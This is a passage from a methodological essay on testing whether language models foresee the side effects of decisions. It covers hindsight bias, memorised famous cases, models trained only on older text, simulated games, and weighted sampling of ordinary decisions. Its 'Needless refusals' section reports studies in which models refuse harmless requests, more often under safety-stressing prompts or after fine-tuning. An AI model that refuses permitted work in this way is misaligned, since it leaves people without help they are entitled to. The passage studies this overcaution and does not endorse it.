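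A forecast dated November 2008 that uses the fact that banks were in trouble breaks the instruction, but it isn't hindsight. The first test mostly caught this kind of violation, and Eliseev and Seleznev saw few direct references to events after the forecast date. In their second test, the cutoff and the forecast date were the same, and all three models failed again. Qwen3 showed clear hindsight in this test. When asked to treat August 2008 as the present and forecast inflation a year later, it cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

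The second test can also fail because of what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. A model knows a lot about the background to any period its training text covers, including things the prompt leaves out. That knowledge may be legitimate for a forecast made in 2008, but the model won't have it for a decision made after its training. Its scores on past decisions can therefore be too high even if it never uses the outcome.

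A model could fail the test without having either bias. It might react to the date 2030 for some unrelated reason, or confuse the forecast date with the cutoff. Eliseev and Seleznev checked the first possibility by varying the date within the years up to 2035, and found effects that were mostly too small to explain the gaps. Passing wouldn't prove much either, since a model could use later knowledge in both versions and make the same forecasts.

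### Citations and accuracy in He's test

If models simply remembered outcomes, they should do better on better-known cases. He tested this on his 40 policies by adding each study's citation count to his statistical model. Citations had no detectable effect on accuracy (odds ratio 1.08, p = 0.84). He concludes that the models are not just looking up famous results.

The estimate is too imprecise to support that. An odds ratio of 1.08 with that p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.3 for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of citations. If the logarithms are natural, the odds of a correct answer for a study with ten times as many citations could be anywhere from about one-fifth as high to about seven times as high.

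The null result is weaker still because He required every policy to be prominent. If all 40 appeared in the models' training text, additional citations would make little difference. A test for an effect of fame would also need obscure policies. Citations are also only a rough measure of how often a story appears in training text. The cobra story, for example, spread widely without any scientific study behind it.

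His other argument is that the models did badly on the daycare fines, although the study is one of the most widely cited in behavioural economics. But he asked the models what would have happened if the policy had *not* been introduced. A model that remembers that lateness rose has to reverse this to get the right answer, "decrease". If it doesn't, it gets the question wrong even though it remembers the case.

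There is some evidence that models missed the "not" in the question. When the correct answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease". He attributes such errors to misleading intuition, but he classed at least five of the 12 policies with that answer as obvious, and intuition should help with those. Most people expect a gun buyback to reduce gun deaths, for example, so a model that answers "decrease" may have missed the "not". Rerunning the test with a question that asks what the policy *did* would help to settle this.

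### Remembering a case and applying a template

A system can also benefit from famous cases without recalling the one it is being tested on. It may have learned a general pattern, such as "a bounty leads to breeding" or "a metric leads to gaming". A system that has learned the first pattern will give the expected answer about Delhi's cobras even if it doesn't recognise the case.

A model can legitimately use templates, as human experts do, and a warning that people may exploit a bounty is often useful. But failed bounties make better stories than successful ones, so a system that learns its templates from retold stories will probably expect failure too often. That error will then raise its score on a test made from the same stories.

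Experiments with puzzles show that models sometimes work out an answer and sometimes recall one. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found evidence of recall by turning 25 well-known logic puzzles into 149 altered versions with different solutions. Eleven leading models were almost perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, often confidently repeating the original solution.

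The same thing happens when the altered version is easier. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) rewrote 97 famous puzzles so that the answer became obvious but the wording stayed similar. All the models did much better on the difficult originals. To check whether the models simply couldn't solve the easy versions, the researchers also rewrote each easy version with a new setting and wording but the same logic. If a model gets that rewrite right and the familiar-looking version wrong, the error probably comes from its memory of the original puzzle.

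In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows has no prize, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) used a variant in which the contestant should not switch, and several models still recommended switching.

Templates better explain the results of *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), which used questions that sound like riddles but have a plain, literal answer, so there was no famous solution to remember. Nine models still responded as if there were a trick in 49.7% of these questions, compared with 82.7% of genuine riddles. The content affected their responses, but the form of a riddle was often enough to make them answer as if there were a trick.

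These results come from puzzles, and newer models may do better on them. Altering a past decision is also harder than altering a puzzle, because a researcher can prove the answer to the new puzzle, but nobody knows what would have happened if Delhi had paid half as much for each cobra. Real decisions with different outcomes are therefore more useful than invented variations.

### A pair of bounties

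Louisiana's nutria bounty is a good case to pair with the cobra story. Nutria are large South American rodents that fur farmers brought to the state in the 1930s, and they now destroy the plants that hold its coastal marshes together. Since 2002 Louisiana has paid registered hunters and trappers for each nutria tail, at first $4 and later $6. In the state wildlife department's annual aerial surveys, the damaged area fell from roughly 80,000 acres at the start to less than a quarter of that within ten years. Hurricanes also struck the coast in that time, so the bounty may not explain the whole decline. The decline also doesn't rule out that some people kept nutria for their tails. But it is hard to reconcile with an ending like Delhi's, in which the bounty leaves more animals than before.

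The researcher describes both schemes in the same way, giving the place, the animal and the reward, and asks whether there will be more or fewer of the animals ten years later. The answer key for this example is based on the Delhi story, despite the lack of evidence for it.

| Delhi cobras | Louisiana nutria | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More | More | A template that bounties backfire |
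| More | Fewer | Good judgement, or memory of both cases |
| Fewer | Fewer | A template that bounties work, or doubt about the Delhi story |
| Fewer | More | Reasoning about which animal is easier to breed |

The answer in the last row would get no marks, although it may be the most thoughtful. People had farmed nutria for decades, but H. M. Phipson knew of no cobra that had bred in captivity. Replacing Delhi's cobras with Hanoi's rats would give the pair a more reliable answer key.

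One pair isn't enough to identify a system's method, so the researcher needs many, and she should count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. A system that always predicts "more" gets half of the items right but none of the pairs, and one that guesses at random gets about a quarter of the pairs right. Pairs can't distinguish foresight from memory if the system remembers both outcomes, which it may, since Louisiana's results are on the internet too.

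### Disguised cases

The easiest way to try to stop a system from remembering is to remove names and dates from the description. When Sarkar and Vafa removed the company's name from 100 of the company calls, GPT-4 still named the company in 70% of them, and in 61% when they also removed the names of its products. In a separate test on calls from 2003 to 2022 with the dates removed, the correlation between the year GPT-4 guessed and the real year was 0.79.

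Famous decisions are probably easier to recognise than company calls. "A sedative that is safe even in large overdoses, sold without prescription in the 1950s" points to thalidomide without naming it. A vaguer description might conceal which drug it was, but it would also leave out facts that a forecaster needs, such as the lack of any tests in pregnancy. A researcher can ask the system to name each disguised case and discard those it identifies. This removes the cases it remembers most clearly, although memory of a case may still influence a system that can't name it.

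### Decisions made after training

Testers don't need to disguise a case if the decision and its outcome both came after the model's training. Eliseev and Seleznev recommend counting from the model's release, because companies' stated training cutoffs are often vague. Using recent decisions also reduces the problem of fame, since nobody yet knows which of them will become notorious.

The drawback of this remedy is the wait for outcomes. The harms of new drugs often take more than four years to be discovered, and by then the model under test would be long out of date. The remedy suits decisions with quick effects, such as changes to a website, much better than drugs or laws.

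Sarkar and Vafa suggest at least separating results for cases from before and after the cutoff. A drop in accuracy after the cutoff, like the one Shi and colleagues found on studies from 2025, may be a sign of lookahead bias. But accuracy may also drop because the newer cases are harder, and if they are easier, they can hide the bias.

### Models trained only on older text

Another option is to keep the same cases and change the model. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models from scratch, each on text that a web crawler had collected by the end of a given year between 2013 and 2024. They asked the models whether each of 61,290 news headlines was good or bad for a company's share price. A model whose training text ended before the headline appeared could predict the next day's return to some extent. The model trained on text up to 2024 predicted it about 17% more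 strongly. This advantage could be much larger for a famous disaster, because far more is written about one than about a share's daily movements.

The 2017 model in this series could be asked about Facebook's ranking change without having been trained on text about it, but it is tiny by current standards. On a broad academic exam with four options per question, it scored 23%, slightly worse than guessing. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), which presents a similar series, describes the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound. A poor result may show only that the model is too weak to do the task.

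Testing foresight on older cases requires models trained only on text from before the outcomes. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it on historical events alongside the larger model from *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), which was trained on text from before 1931. For events before its cutoff, the 1913 model gave the right year and some correct further detail at most 6.2% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the talkie model.

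Keeping later text out of the training data also proved difficult. Luo and colleagues found that their model with a 1913 cutoff had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The library records they used sometimes dated a journal by its first issue, so later volumes were included. Such leaks were rare, affecting at most 0.6% of the later events they asked about.

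Even with a perfect cutoff, a model could remember the answer to the cobra question, because the 1913 training text includes *Hansard*, where an MP treated snake breeding as a fact in 1907. Sarkar and Vafa also point out that a collection of old texts can reveal later events through which texts it includes. If archives kept and digitised the papers on a drug because it later caused a scandal, a model might learn that drugs with many surviving papers are dangerous, even though every page predates the scandal.

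### Simulated worlds

A system can't remember an outcome that hasn't happened yet. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations found cities, trade and fight. The forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts events between turns 90 and 270, such as whether a civilisation's treasury will exceed a certain sum. The game then continues, and its results show which predictions were right.

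Researchers can also run the game twice from the same point. Lee, Merrill and Karger copied a saved game, changed one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and let the altered game continue. This gives a record of what happened both with and without the decision, which is never available for real past decisions.

The models did not forecast very well when they had no outcomes to remember. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The nine models they compared most fully ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models may do better, but these results show that forecasting can be hard even for models that had no trouble reading the reports.

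It is less clear whether a model that scores well in the game would also foresee the effects of real decisions. Across 30 models, rankings on this test and on a test with real-world questions had a correlation of 0.43, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Freeciv's civilisations also follow fixed rules, and Lee, Merrill and Karger warn that forecasting skill may not transfer to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents. Many famous side effects arose because people adapted. If a simulated government offered a bounty on cobras, nobody in the game would breed them to collect it unless a programmer had anticipated that response.

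## Do language models predict too much harm?

A model that has learned about bounties mainly from stories in which they fail will probably predict failure too often. It is hard to tell whether current models do this, because several other errors look similar. Models often predict that something will happen when nothing does, but the evidence on whether they overpredict harm is mixed.

### Four errors that look alike

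Suppose a town plans to raise its parking charges and asks a model for help. The model could go wrong in four ways:

- It predicts an event that never happens, such as a protest by shopkeepers.
- It predicts a real effect but makes it too large, such as a 10% fall in shoppers when the actual fall is 2%.
- It predicts a serious harm that never happens, such as badly parked cars delaying ambulances.
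- It refuses to help write the announcement, although the request is harmless.

Only the ambulance prediction is clearly a false alarm. A protest may do no serious harm, and a model that exaggerates effects may also exaggerate benefits, such as a large drop in traffic. But exaggeration can produce false alarms. If the researcher had set the threshold for serious harm at a 5% fall in shoppers, the model's predicted 10% fall would have counted as serious harm, while the actual 2% fall would not.

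### Events that never happen

Le and colleagues tested whether models can predict inaction. They recorded whom each measure helped or harmed and how companies, officials and other actors responded to it. They collected 2,466 pairs, each made up of a measure and an actor. In 1,201 pairs, the actor did something in public, such as lobbying or suing. In the other 1,265, the researchers verified that the actor did nothing.

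The model played the actor. It read a summary of the measure and a history of what the actor had done about earlier measures. It then had to list every public action it would take, or return an empty list if it would take none. The table shows how often two models correctly returned an empty list for each of three versions of the history.

| History in the prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
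| Past actions only | 60% | 1% |
| Past actions, what each was meant to change, and who else was involved | 91% | 5% |
| Past actions and the actor's motives | 27% | 1% |

Qwen almost always predicted an action. DeepSeek predicted almost none with the prompt that gave it 91%, so that score overstates how much better it did. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored only 0.05 for naming the right actions with that prompt, compared with 0.19 when the history listed only past actions.

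The histories in the prompt may have encouraged Qwen's error, because they were selected on the outcome and covered only measures on which the actor had done something. Anyone who reads about ten laws that a company lobbied against, and none that it ignored, will expect it to lobby again. This selection can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek received the same kinds of history and often predicted inaction. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

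Playing a role may also make models overpredict. When models played one group at a time, they claimed to be affected by a measure far more often than the records showed. In the records, a measure affected about five of the 34 groups. The models did better when they judged all 34 groups together. Some of the extra claims may have been correct, because the records leave out some affected groups.

*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Freeciv, the strategy game used in ForecastBench-Sim. Like ForecastBench-Sim, it ran saved games with and without a change, such as the destruction of a city, so nobody had to search for evidence of what would happen without it. It also added placebo changes, which should have had little or no effect on the outcome. The models forecast quantities such as a civilisation's wealth in each version.

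Most of the eleven models revised their forecasts about as much for placebo changes as for real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's average revision was 0.17 standardised units in both cases. Claude Opus 5's revisions were much smaller but also nearly equal, at 0.07 for real changes and 0.06 for placebos. Some of the revisions may be random variation, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

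The problem varies with what the model is given. When Li and colleagues also gave Sol a manual on the game, calculation tools, and a procedure for keeping its answers consistent, its revisions for placebos fell to about a seventh of those for real changes.

### Effects that are too large

The best-known evidence that models exaggerate effects comes from a study of GPT-4. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used the model to simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments, where researchers show people different messages and compare their responses. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual sizes of 476 effects. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 469 effects.

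GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the *Nature* study. This is compatible with a high correlation, because doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged.

*Can AI replace human subjects?* found a similar pattern when GPT-4 replaced the participants in 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects, but most of its effects were larger than the originals, and only 19% of its confidence intervals contained the original effect size.

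Results for later models are more mixed. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared effect sizes in models' and people's judgements about the social meaning of language. A GPT model came close to the human effect sizes, while Claude's accuracy varied with the prompt. Gemini's effects were consistently too large, often more than two or three times too large where factors interacted.

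Li and colleagues measured the same thing in Freeciv. The table covers predictions in which the model got the direction of the effect right, and gives the size of the predicted effect as a percentage of the actual effect.

| Model | Median predicted effect | Less than half the actual effect | More than double |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160% | 9% of predictions | 34% of predictions |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 131% | 17% | 35% |
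| Kimi K3 | 104% | 19% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100% | 26% | 22% |
| Inkling | 96% | 27% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86% | 33% | 17% |

Sol usually overshot, while Opus 5 undershot slightly more often than it overshot. The figures for these two models are less certain than the others because each is based on only about 100 predictions. In a second set of games with different rules, Opus 5's median rose to 100% and Sol's to 176%.

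Individual predictions can be far off even when the median is close to 100% of the actual effect. Half of GLM-5.3's predictions fell between 46% and 200% of the actual effect, and the rest were further off. Halving every prediction would help with GPT-4's survey results, but it would make GLM-5.3's low predictions worse.

Li and colleagues also scored the models on all the effects, including those where they got the direction wrong:

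score = 1 − (sum of the errors ÷ sum of the actual effects, ignoring signs)

Predicting no effect every time scores 0, because each error then equals the actual effect. A prediction in the right direction still scores below 0 if it is more than double the actual effect. In the main set of games, all eleven models did worse than predicting no effect every time, with scores from −0.08 for Opus 5 to −0.65 for gpt-oss-120b.

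This supports the suspicion that models expect too much to happen, but not that they expect too much harm, because the errors included gains as well as losses and nobody in the game was adapting to a new policy the way real people do.

### Measuring bias about harm

The most direct check is to compare a model's average predicted probability of harm with how often harm occurred:

bias = average predicted probability of harm − harm share

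If a model gives a random sample of decisions an average probability of 30% of having a serious side effect, and 5% of them have one, its bias is +25 percentage points. A case set made up only of disasters can never show such a bias, because every case had a serious side effect and the model's average can't exceed 100%. Even a very pessimistic model will appear to predict too little harm on this set if its average is below 100%.

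A full answer also needs separate results for harmful and harmless cases. Le and colleagues' test includes both, asking the model whether each measure helped or harmed an affected group. They report only accuracy and macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to the two answers, and neither shows whether a model predicts too much harm or too little. Suppose a measure helps 100 groups and harms 100 others. A model whose only errors are predicting harm for 30 of the helped groups has an accuracy of 85%. A model whose only errors are predicting benefit for 30 of the harmed groups has the same accuracy and the same macro-F1, even though it predicts too little harm rather than too much.

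DeepSeek-V3 was 59% accurate on one version of this task, below the 62% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. Its mistakes could have been false alarms, missed harms or both. Counting the two separately would help show whether it predicts too much harm.

He's test of 40 prominent policies provides weak evidence that language models don't predict too much harm. The models rarely answered "yes" to the yes/no items that suggested a harm, but "no" was always the correct answer and the policies were well known.

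*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found a clear bias towards optimism about a much smaller kind of failure, a learner getting the next step of a problem wrong. GPT-4.1's estimates of the probability that the learner would get the step right were 32.5 percentage points too high on average, and 46.8 points too high when it had more context. It could also barely distinguish steps that learners got right from steps they got wrong. Given one of each, it assigned the higher probability to the correct step only 53% of the time, or 57% with more context, compared with 50% for guessing.

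The result shows that models are not pessimistic about everything, although a wrong step in an exercise is not a serious side effect, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025. A model could expect students to succeed and government programmes to fail, so a bias measured in one field may not apply in another.

### Needless refusals

People who find chatbots overcautious are often thinking of refusals. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "How to kill a Python process?", which models often refuse to answer because of the word "kill", even though it is a harmless question about stopping a computer program.

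Wu and colleagues wrote 600 requests, each combining a background sentence with a question, so that they could make a harmless question sound alarming. Twelve openly available models refused between 5% and 65% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming. They conclude that models trained to reason before answering refuse more often, but their figures are mixed. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B refused 57%, compared with 38% for the standard version, whereas a reasoning model based on Llama refused only 9%, compared with 43% for the standard Llama-3.1-8B.

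Qwen2.5-7B also answered fewer harmless prompts when its instructions stressed safety. On a separate set of harmless prompts containing sensitive words, it answered 65.6% with no special instructions and 45.7% with the safety instructions. If wording affects forecasts in the same way, asking "What could go wrong?" may produce more predictions of harm than asking "What will happen?" A researcher could check this by asking the model both questions about the same ordinary decisions.

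However, high refusal rates are only weak evidence that a model overestimates harm. Suppose a developer considers a harmful answer 19 times as bad as a needless refusal. The model should then refuse whenever the probability of harm exceeds 5%, since 0.05 × 19 equals 0.95 × 1. It would refuse many harmless requests even if its probabilities were accurate. A model can also refuse because a word in the request resembles one in its safety training, without estimating any probability.

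### Could models predict too little failure?

Language models could also have the opposite bias. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Sungmin Lee (2026) argues that models overestimate success because scientists seldom publish their failures. Lee cites a comparison in which 96% of 152 standard psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 papers that journals had agreed to publish before anyone knew the results. A model trained mostly on standard papers could learn that most experiments work.

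This error might be serious in medicine. More than 90% of the drug candidates that enter clinical trials are never approved, but far more is written about successful drugs than about abandoned ones.

Lee proposes an experiment but reports no result. A researcher would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from a public register, give several models only the information available when each trial began, and ask them for each trial's probability of success. Lee expects the models to overestimate the probability of success for trials that failed.

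The proposed measures would not quite settle whether language models predict too much harm. The main one is how well a model ranks successful trials above failed ones, which would stay the same if the model raised every probability by ten points. Lee would also examine the probabilities given to the failed trials, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives some of those a high chance of success. Comparing the average predicted probability of success with the share of trials that succeeded would be better. The trials would also need to end after the models were trained, so that the models could not have memorized the results.

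Even if Lee is right, models could predict too much harm. A drug can fail a trial because it does nothing, without causing any side effects. Journals that prefer positive results are also more likely to publish a study showing that a chemical causes cancer than one finding no link. Publication bias could therefore make a model too confident both that a drug will work and that it will have side effects. This would fit the EconCausal results, in which models did worst when a study had found no significant effect.

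Whether models predict too much harm probably depends on the field. A model may learn about new drugs mostly from research papers, but about bounties mostly from news stories and retrospectives. An average across all fields could hide an optimistic bias in one and a pessimistic bias in another.

### Training on disasters

A case set can also create a bias if someone uses it to train a model. Developers often adapt a general model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose every example describes a decision and gives "harm" as the answer. A common penalty in this kind of training is:

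penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct answer)

A model that gives "harm" a probability of 50% has a penalty of 0.69 per example. Raising the probability to 99% for every decision cuts this to 0.01. The model can make almost all of this improvement without learning anything about which decisions are dangerous.

Adding a few harmless examples doesn't remove the problem. If 90% of the examples are harmful and a description gives no clue about the outcome, the model minimises its penalty by predicting a 90% chance of harm. That would be far too high for ordinary decisions if 5% of them led to harm. Correcting for the base rate afterwards would work only if the model's probabilities matched the frequency of harm in the set.

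The effect of a model's original training is harder to predict. Most of the training text is not about decisions, and the model learns to continue many kinds of writing. It may continue the opening of a case study with a disaster and that of a press release with a success. Many disaster stories in the training text need not make the model predict harm from every proposal, but they could make it do so when a prompt resembles the start of such a story.

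A fine-tuning experiment by Wu and colleagues offers indirect evidence that a small set of examples can make a model more cautious, though the effect depended on both the model and the form of the examples. They trained two models on 4,000 harmful and harmless requests with suitable responses. When the training responses contained only the final answer, Mistral-7B went from answering 70.7% of harmless test prompts to 41.9%, while Qwen2.5-7B rose slightly from 65.6% to 68.7%. When the responses also included reasoning about consequences, Mistral-7B answered 67.9%.

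Neither Wu and colleagues nor Lee tested whether training on disasters makes a model predict more harm. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning one copy of a model on famous disasters and another copy on an equal number of randomly drawn decisions. If the first copy raised more false alarms on a new sample of ordinary decisions, the choice of training cases would be the likely cause. The researcher would also have to compare the two copies' sensitivity, since the first might also correctly predict more real harms.

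A model may not need retraining to make better use of base rates. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next for the probability of events such as the capture of a city. Without base rates, it did worse than a simple reference forecast, which for most questions was the frequency of such events. When the prompt supplied the base rates, it did slightly better than the reference. The score doesn't show whether the model's original probabilities were too high or too low, but an official assessing a new proposal could also put base rates in the prompt if someone had counted how often similar decisions went wrong.

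## How can unremarkable decisions be sampled and labelled?

The most reliable way to build a set of ordinary decisions is to sample them at random from a complete list. Medical researchers developed most of this method to evaluate diagnostic tests.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a system could warn a drug regulator about side effects. She publishes a plan before drawing any cases:

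1. Define the decision. Here it is the first approval of a new drug for sale in the United States.
2. Set the severity threshold. She counts a safety withdrawal or a new boxed warning. These are imperfect measures of damage, but anyone can look them up.
3. Choose the sampling frame, the full list of decisions. She takes every new drug approved from 2001 to 2010.
4. Draw the cases with a random number generator before looking at what happened to any of them.
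5. Fix the follow-up period at ten years from each approval. A warning in the eleventh year doesn't count for any drug.
6. Have someone who does not know the outcome describe each decision, using only documents that existed at the time.
7. Search the same sources for harm, for the same length of time, in every case.
8. Label each case without seeing the system's answers.

If the researcher draws a drug that hardly anyone has written about, she keeps it, because replacing it with a better-documented one would make the selection depend on fame again.

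*Pivotal Evaluation of the Accuracy of a Biomarker* (Pepe, Feng and colleagues, 2008) recommends a similar order for evaluating blood tests and other biological markers. Researchers collect the specimens before anyone knows who has the disease, then choose patients and healthy people at random from the same group, and analyse the specimens without knowing whose they are.

### Where to find a complete list

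| Sampling frame | One entry | Record of harm | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approvals | A new drug | Safety actions and reports to the regulator | Rejected drugs |
| Trial registry | A clinical trial | Results posted by whoever ran the trial | Trials without posted results, and harms that appear later |
| Published rules | A new regulation | Usually none, so the researcher has to search | Informal decisions |
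| Product-experiment archive | A tested change | Measurements made during the experiment | Changes released without a test, and effects nobody measured |

Trial registries are convenient because they use the same form for every trial. On ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest registry, the results include how many people in each group had a serious adverse event, such as a death or a hospital stay, whatever the cause. *TrialBench* (2024), a collection of data sets for AI, labels 31,306 trials by whether serious adverse events occurred. But seriously ill people have such events under any treatment, so this label is little help in judging the decision to treat.

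Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A novel language model for predicting serious adverse event results*, instead tried to predict whether a larger share of patients would have serious adverse events in the experimental group than in the control group. That happened in about 26% of their 22,107 two-group trials, though a difference of one patient can be enough for a trial to count. The sampling frame is also narrower than the registry, because only 21% of the registered studies that tested a treatment had posted results by March 2024.

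A product archive works as a frame only if it lists every experiment. The agency library that Dooskin studied is closer to a showcase.

Many decisions are not on any list. A researcher can sometimes compile one, for instance from every item that a town council approved in a given year, but nobody records all company reorganisations or ministers' informal promises. A test drawn from registers covers foresight only in fields that someone regulates or measures, and the score may not hold in other fields.

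### Searching equally hard

If the researcher reads public inquiry reports for notorious cases but runs only a quick web search for the rest, she'll find more harm in the notorious cases partly because she looked harder. Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues (1992), in *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies*, give the general principle that errors of measurement should not differ between the sick and healthy people being compared. To apply this to decisions, she can use the same databases and search terms for every case and spend the same amount of time on each, say three hours.

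Even then, harm will be easier to find in some cases than others. In the balanced sample that Hu and colleagues used, serious events affected a larger share of patients in the experimental group in 60% of trials with more than 100 participants and 39% of smaller trials. Larger trials may test riskier treatments, but smaller trials also have fewer events, so a difference is less likely to show. The researcher should therefore record how much evidence there was to search and how long she searched.

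She needs four labels:

- **Harm found.** The search turned up a harm above the threshold.
- **None found after this search.** Most ordinary decisions will end up here.
- **None occurred.** Someone measured the relevant harms well enough to have detected a serious one, for example in a large study with a comparison group.
- **Unknown.** The records are missing.

Evaluators can then calculate specificity twice, first using only the cases where no harm occurred and then including the "none found" cases. If the system raises alarms far more often in the "none found" cases, some of those alarms may point to real harms that nobody noticed. This comparison is rough because well-studied decisions differ from neglected ones in other ways.

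Harm can cause records to go missing. *Selection bias and other miscellaneous biases*, a chapter from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, describes a study of former flight attendants in which 65% of the living women responded, but relatives responded for only 41% of those who had died. A company ruined by a decision may likewise leave nobody to answer questions about it. The researcher can keep such cases in the sample, label them unknown, and report the results twice, once counting them all as harmful and once as harmless.

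### Labelling without the system's answers

A plausible prediction can make an ambiguous record look like confirmation, so the people who label the cases should not see what the system predicted. Two people should label each case separately, because their disagreements show how often the rules leave room for judgement.

Agreement between labellers doesn't prove that the labels are right. Dooskin asked 15 experts to predict the results of website experiments. The experts agreed fairly well, but their predictions matched the real results no better than chance. Labels should therefore come from recorded outcomes, not from a sense of how such decisions usually turn out.

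The agency's library shows how that sense can get into an answer key. Dooskin recalculated the statistics for 336 recorded winners and found that 148 (44%) came from tests without a statistically significant difference. Answers from the tested model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the full set of labels slightly better than the significant ones alone. Dooskin suspects that the model and the agency share folk wisdom about web design. That would explain the pattern, but the difference is small and could be due to chance.

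### Describing dull decisions

The only record of an unremarkable decision may be a two-paragraph notice, while a famous one may have hundreds of pages written about it. If the researcher describes each decision using whatever she can find, the system may be able to guess which decisions were harmful from the length of the description.

A researcher can make case descriptions less likely to reveal the outcome by using a standard form with the same fields and word limit for every case, and writing "not recorded" wherever the documents give no answer. She can then check whether a simple program predicts harm from only the word count and the number of fields marked "not recorded". If it does, the forms still reveal the outcome.

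Official records can also change after the outcome, so the safest source is the version of a registration or proposed rule on file on the day of the decision.

### Oversampling rare harms

If 5% of decisions are harmful, a random sample of 600 will contain only about 30 harmful ones. If the sampling frame already records whether each decision caused harm, the researcher can sample harmful decisions at a higher rate. This is selection on the outcome, but as with King and Zeng's record of wars, she knows how much she has oversampled and can correct for it.

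Suppose the sampling frame has 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are harmful. An evaluator tests the system on 200 of the harmful decisions and 400 of the other 9,500, all drawn at random. The system's sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 90%, so it correctly predicts harm 160 times and raises 40 false alarms. The raw positive predictive value is 160 ÷ 200, or 80%.

That figure is far too high, because the sample contains 40% of the harmful decisions but only about 4% of the harmless ones. To correct it, she gives each case a weight:

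weight = 1 ÷ probability of being drawn

Each harmful case gets a weight of 500 ÷ 200, or 2.5, because it represents 2.5 decisions in the frame. Each harmless case gets a weight of 9,500 ÷ 400, or 23.75. The 160 correct warnings therefore represent 400 decisions, and the 40 false alarms represent 950. The weighted positive predictive value is 400 ÷ 1,350, or about 30%.

Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, tried this on 1,295 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, of whom 289 had one. They repeatedly combined those 289 with equally many patients drawn from the other 1,006. In these samples, about 60% of positive blood tests were correct. After the patients without a clot were weighted to represent all 1,006, the figure was 30%, the same as for all 1,295 patients. Such weights can't be calculated for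 a list of famous disasters, because nobody knows how many decisions it was drawn from.

The weights are also needed to measure calibration. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, studied a model that predicts breast cancer. Among 4,377 Dutch women, 163 developed the disease within ten years, 1.69 times as many as the model predicted. In samples with one healthy woman for each patient, the unweighted ratio of observed to predicted cases was 18.38, and weighting reduced it to 1.68. A researcher who forgot the weights in a foresight test could conclude that a system predicts far too little harm when it predicts too much.

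Hu and colleagues balanced their trials in a similar way, which raised the share with harm from 26% to 50%. Their best model was 72% accurate. Always predicting "no harm" would be 50% accurate on the balanced trials but 74% accurate on all 22,107. If the test trials were evenly split, the model's published scores imply a sensitivity of about 77% and a specificity of about 67%. About 70% of its warnings would then be correct in the balanced set, but only about 45% across all the trials.

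A case keeps the weight of the group it was sampled from, even if the researcher later changes its label. Suppose a closer search finds serious harm in eight of the 400 supposedly harmless decisions, and the system had flagged two of them. Each still has a weight of 23.75, so the eight represent 190 harmful decisions originally classed as harmless. The system's estimated sensitivity falls from 80% to 65% (447.5 ÷ 690).

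If the frame doesn't record harm, as with most published rules, she would have to search all 10,000 decisions to sort them by outcome. She can instead take a plain random sample, or draw more heavily from types of decision she expects to be risky. The second option also needs weights.

### Matched controls

Researchers can also match the harmless cases to the harmful ones. For each drug that caused serious harm, they pick a harmless drug of the same class, approved in the same year. A system then has to tell similar drugs apart, and can't score well just by knowing that one class is more dangerous than another or that older drugs had weaker safety tests.

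But a matched set doesn't show how useful it is to know a drug's class. Suppose a register contains 100 drugs in a risky class, 20 of them harmful, and 900 other drugs, 10 of them harmful. A crude system flags every drug in the risky class and no others.

| | Whole register | Matched set, unweighted | Matched set, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful drugs flagged | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
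| Harmless drugs flagged | 80 of 970 | 20 of 30 | 80 of 970 |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Specificity | 92% | 33% | 92% |

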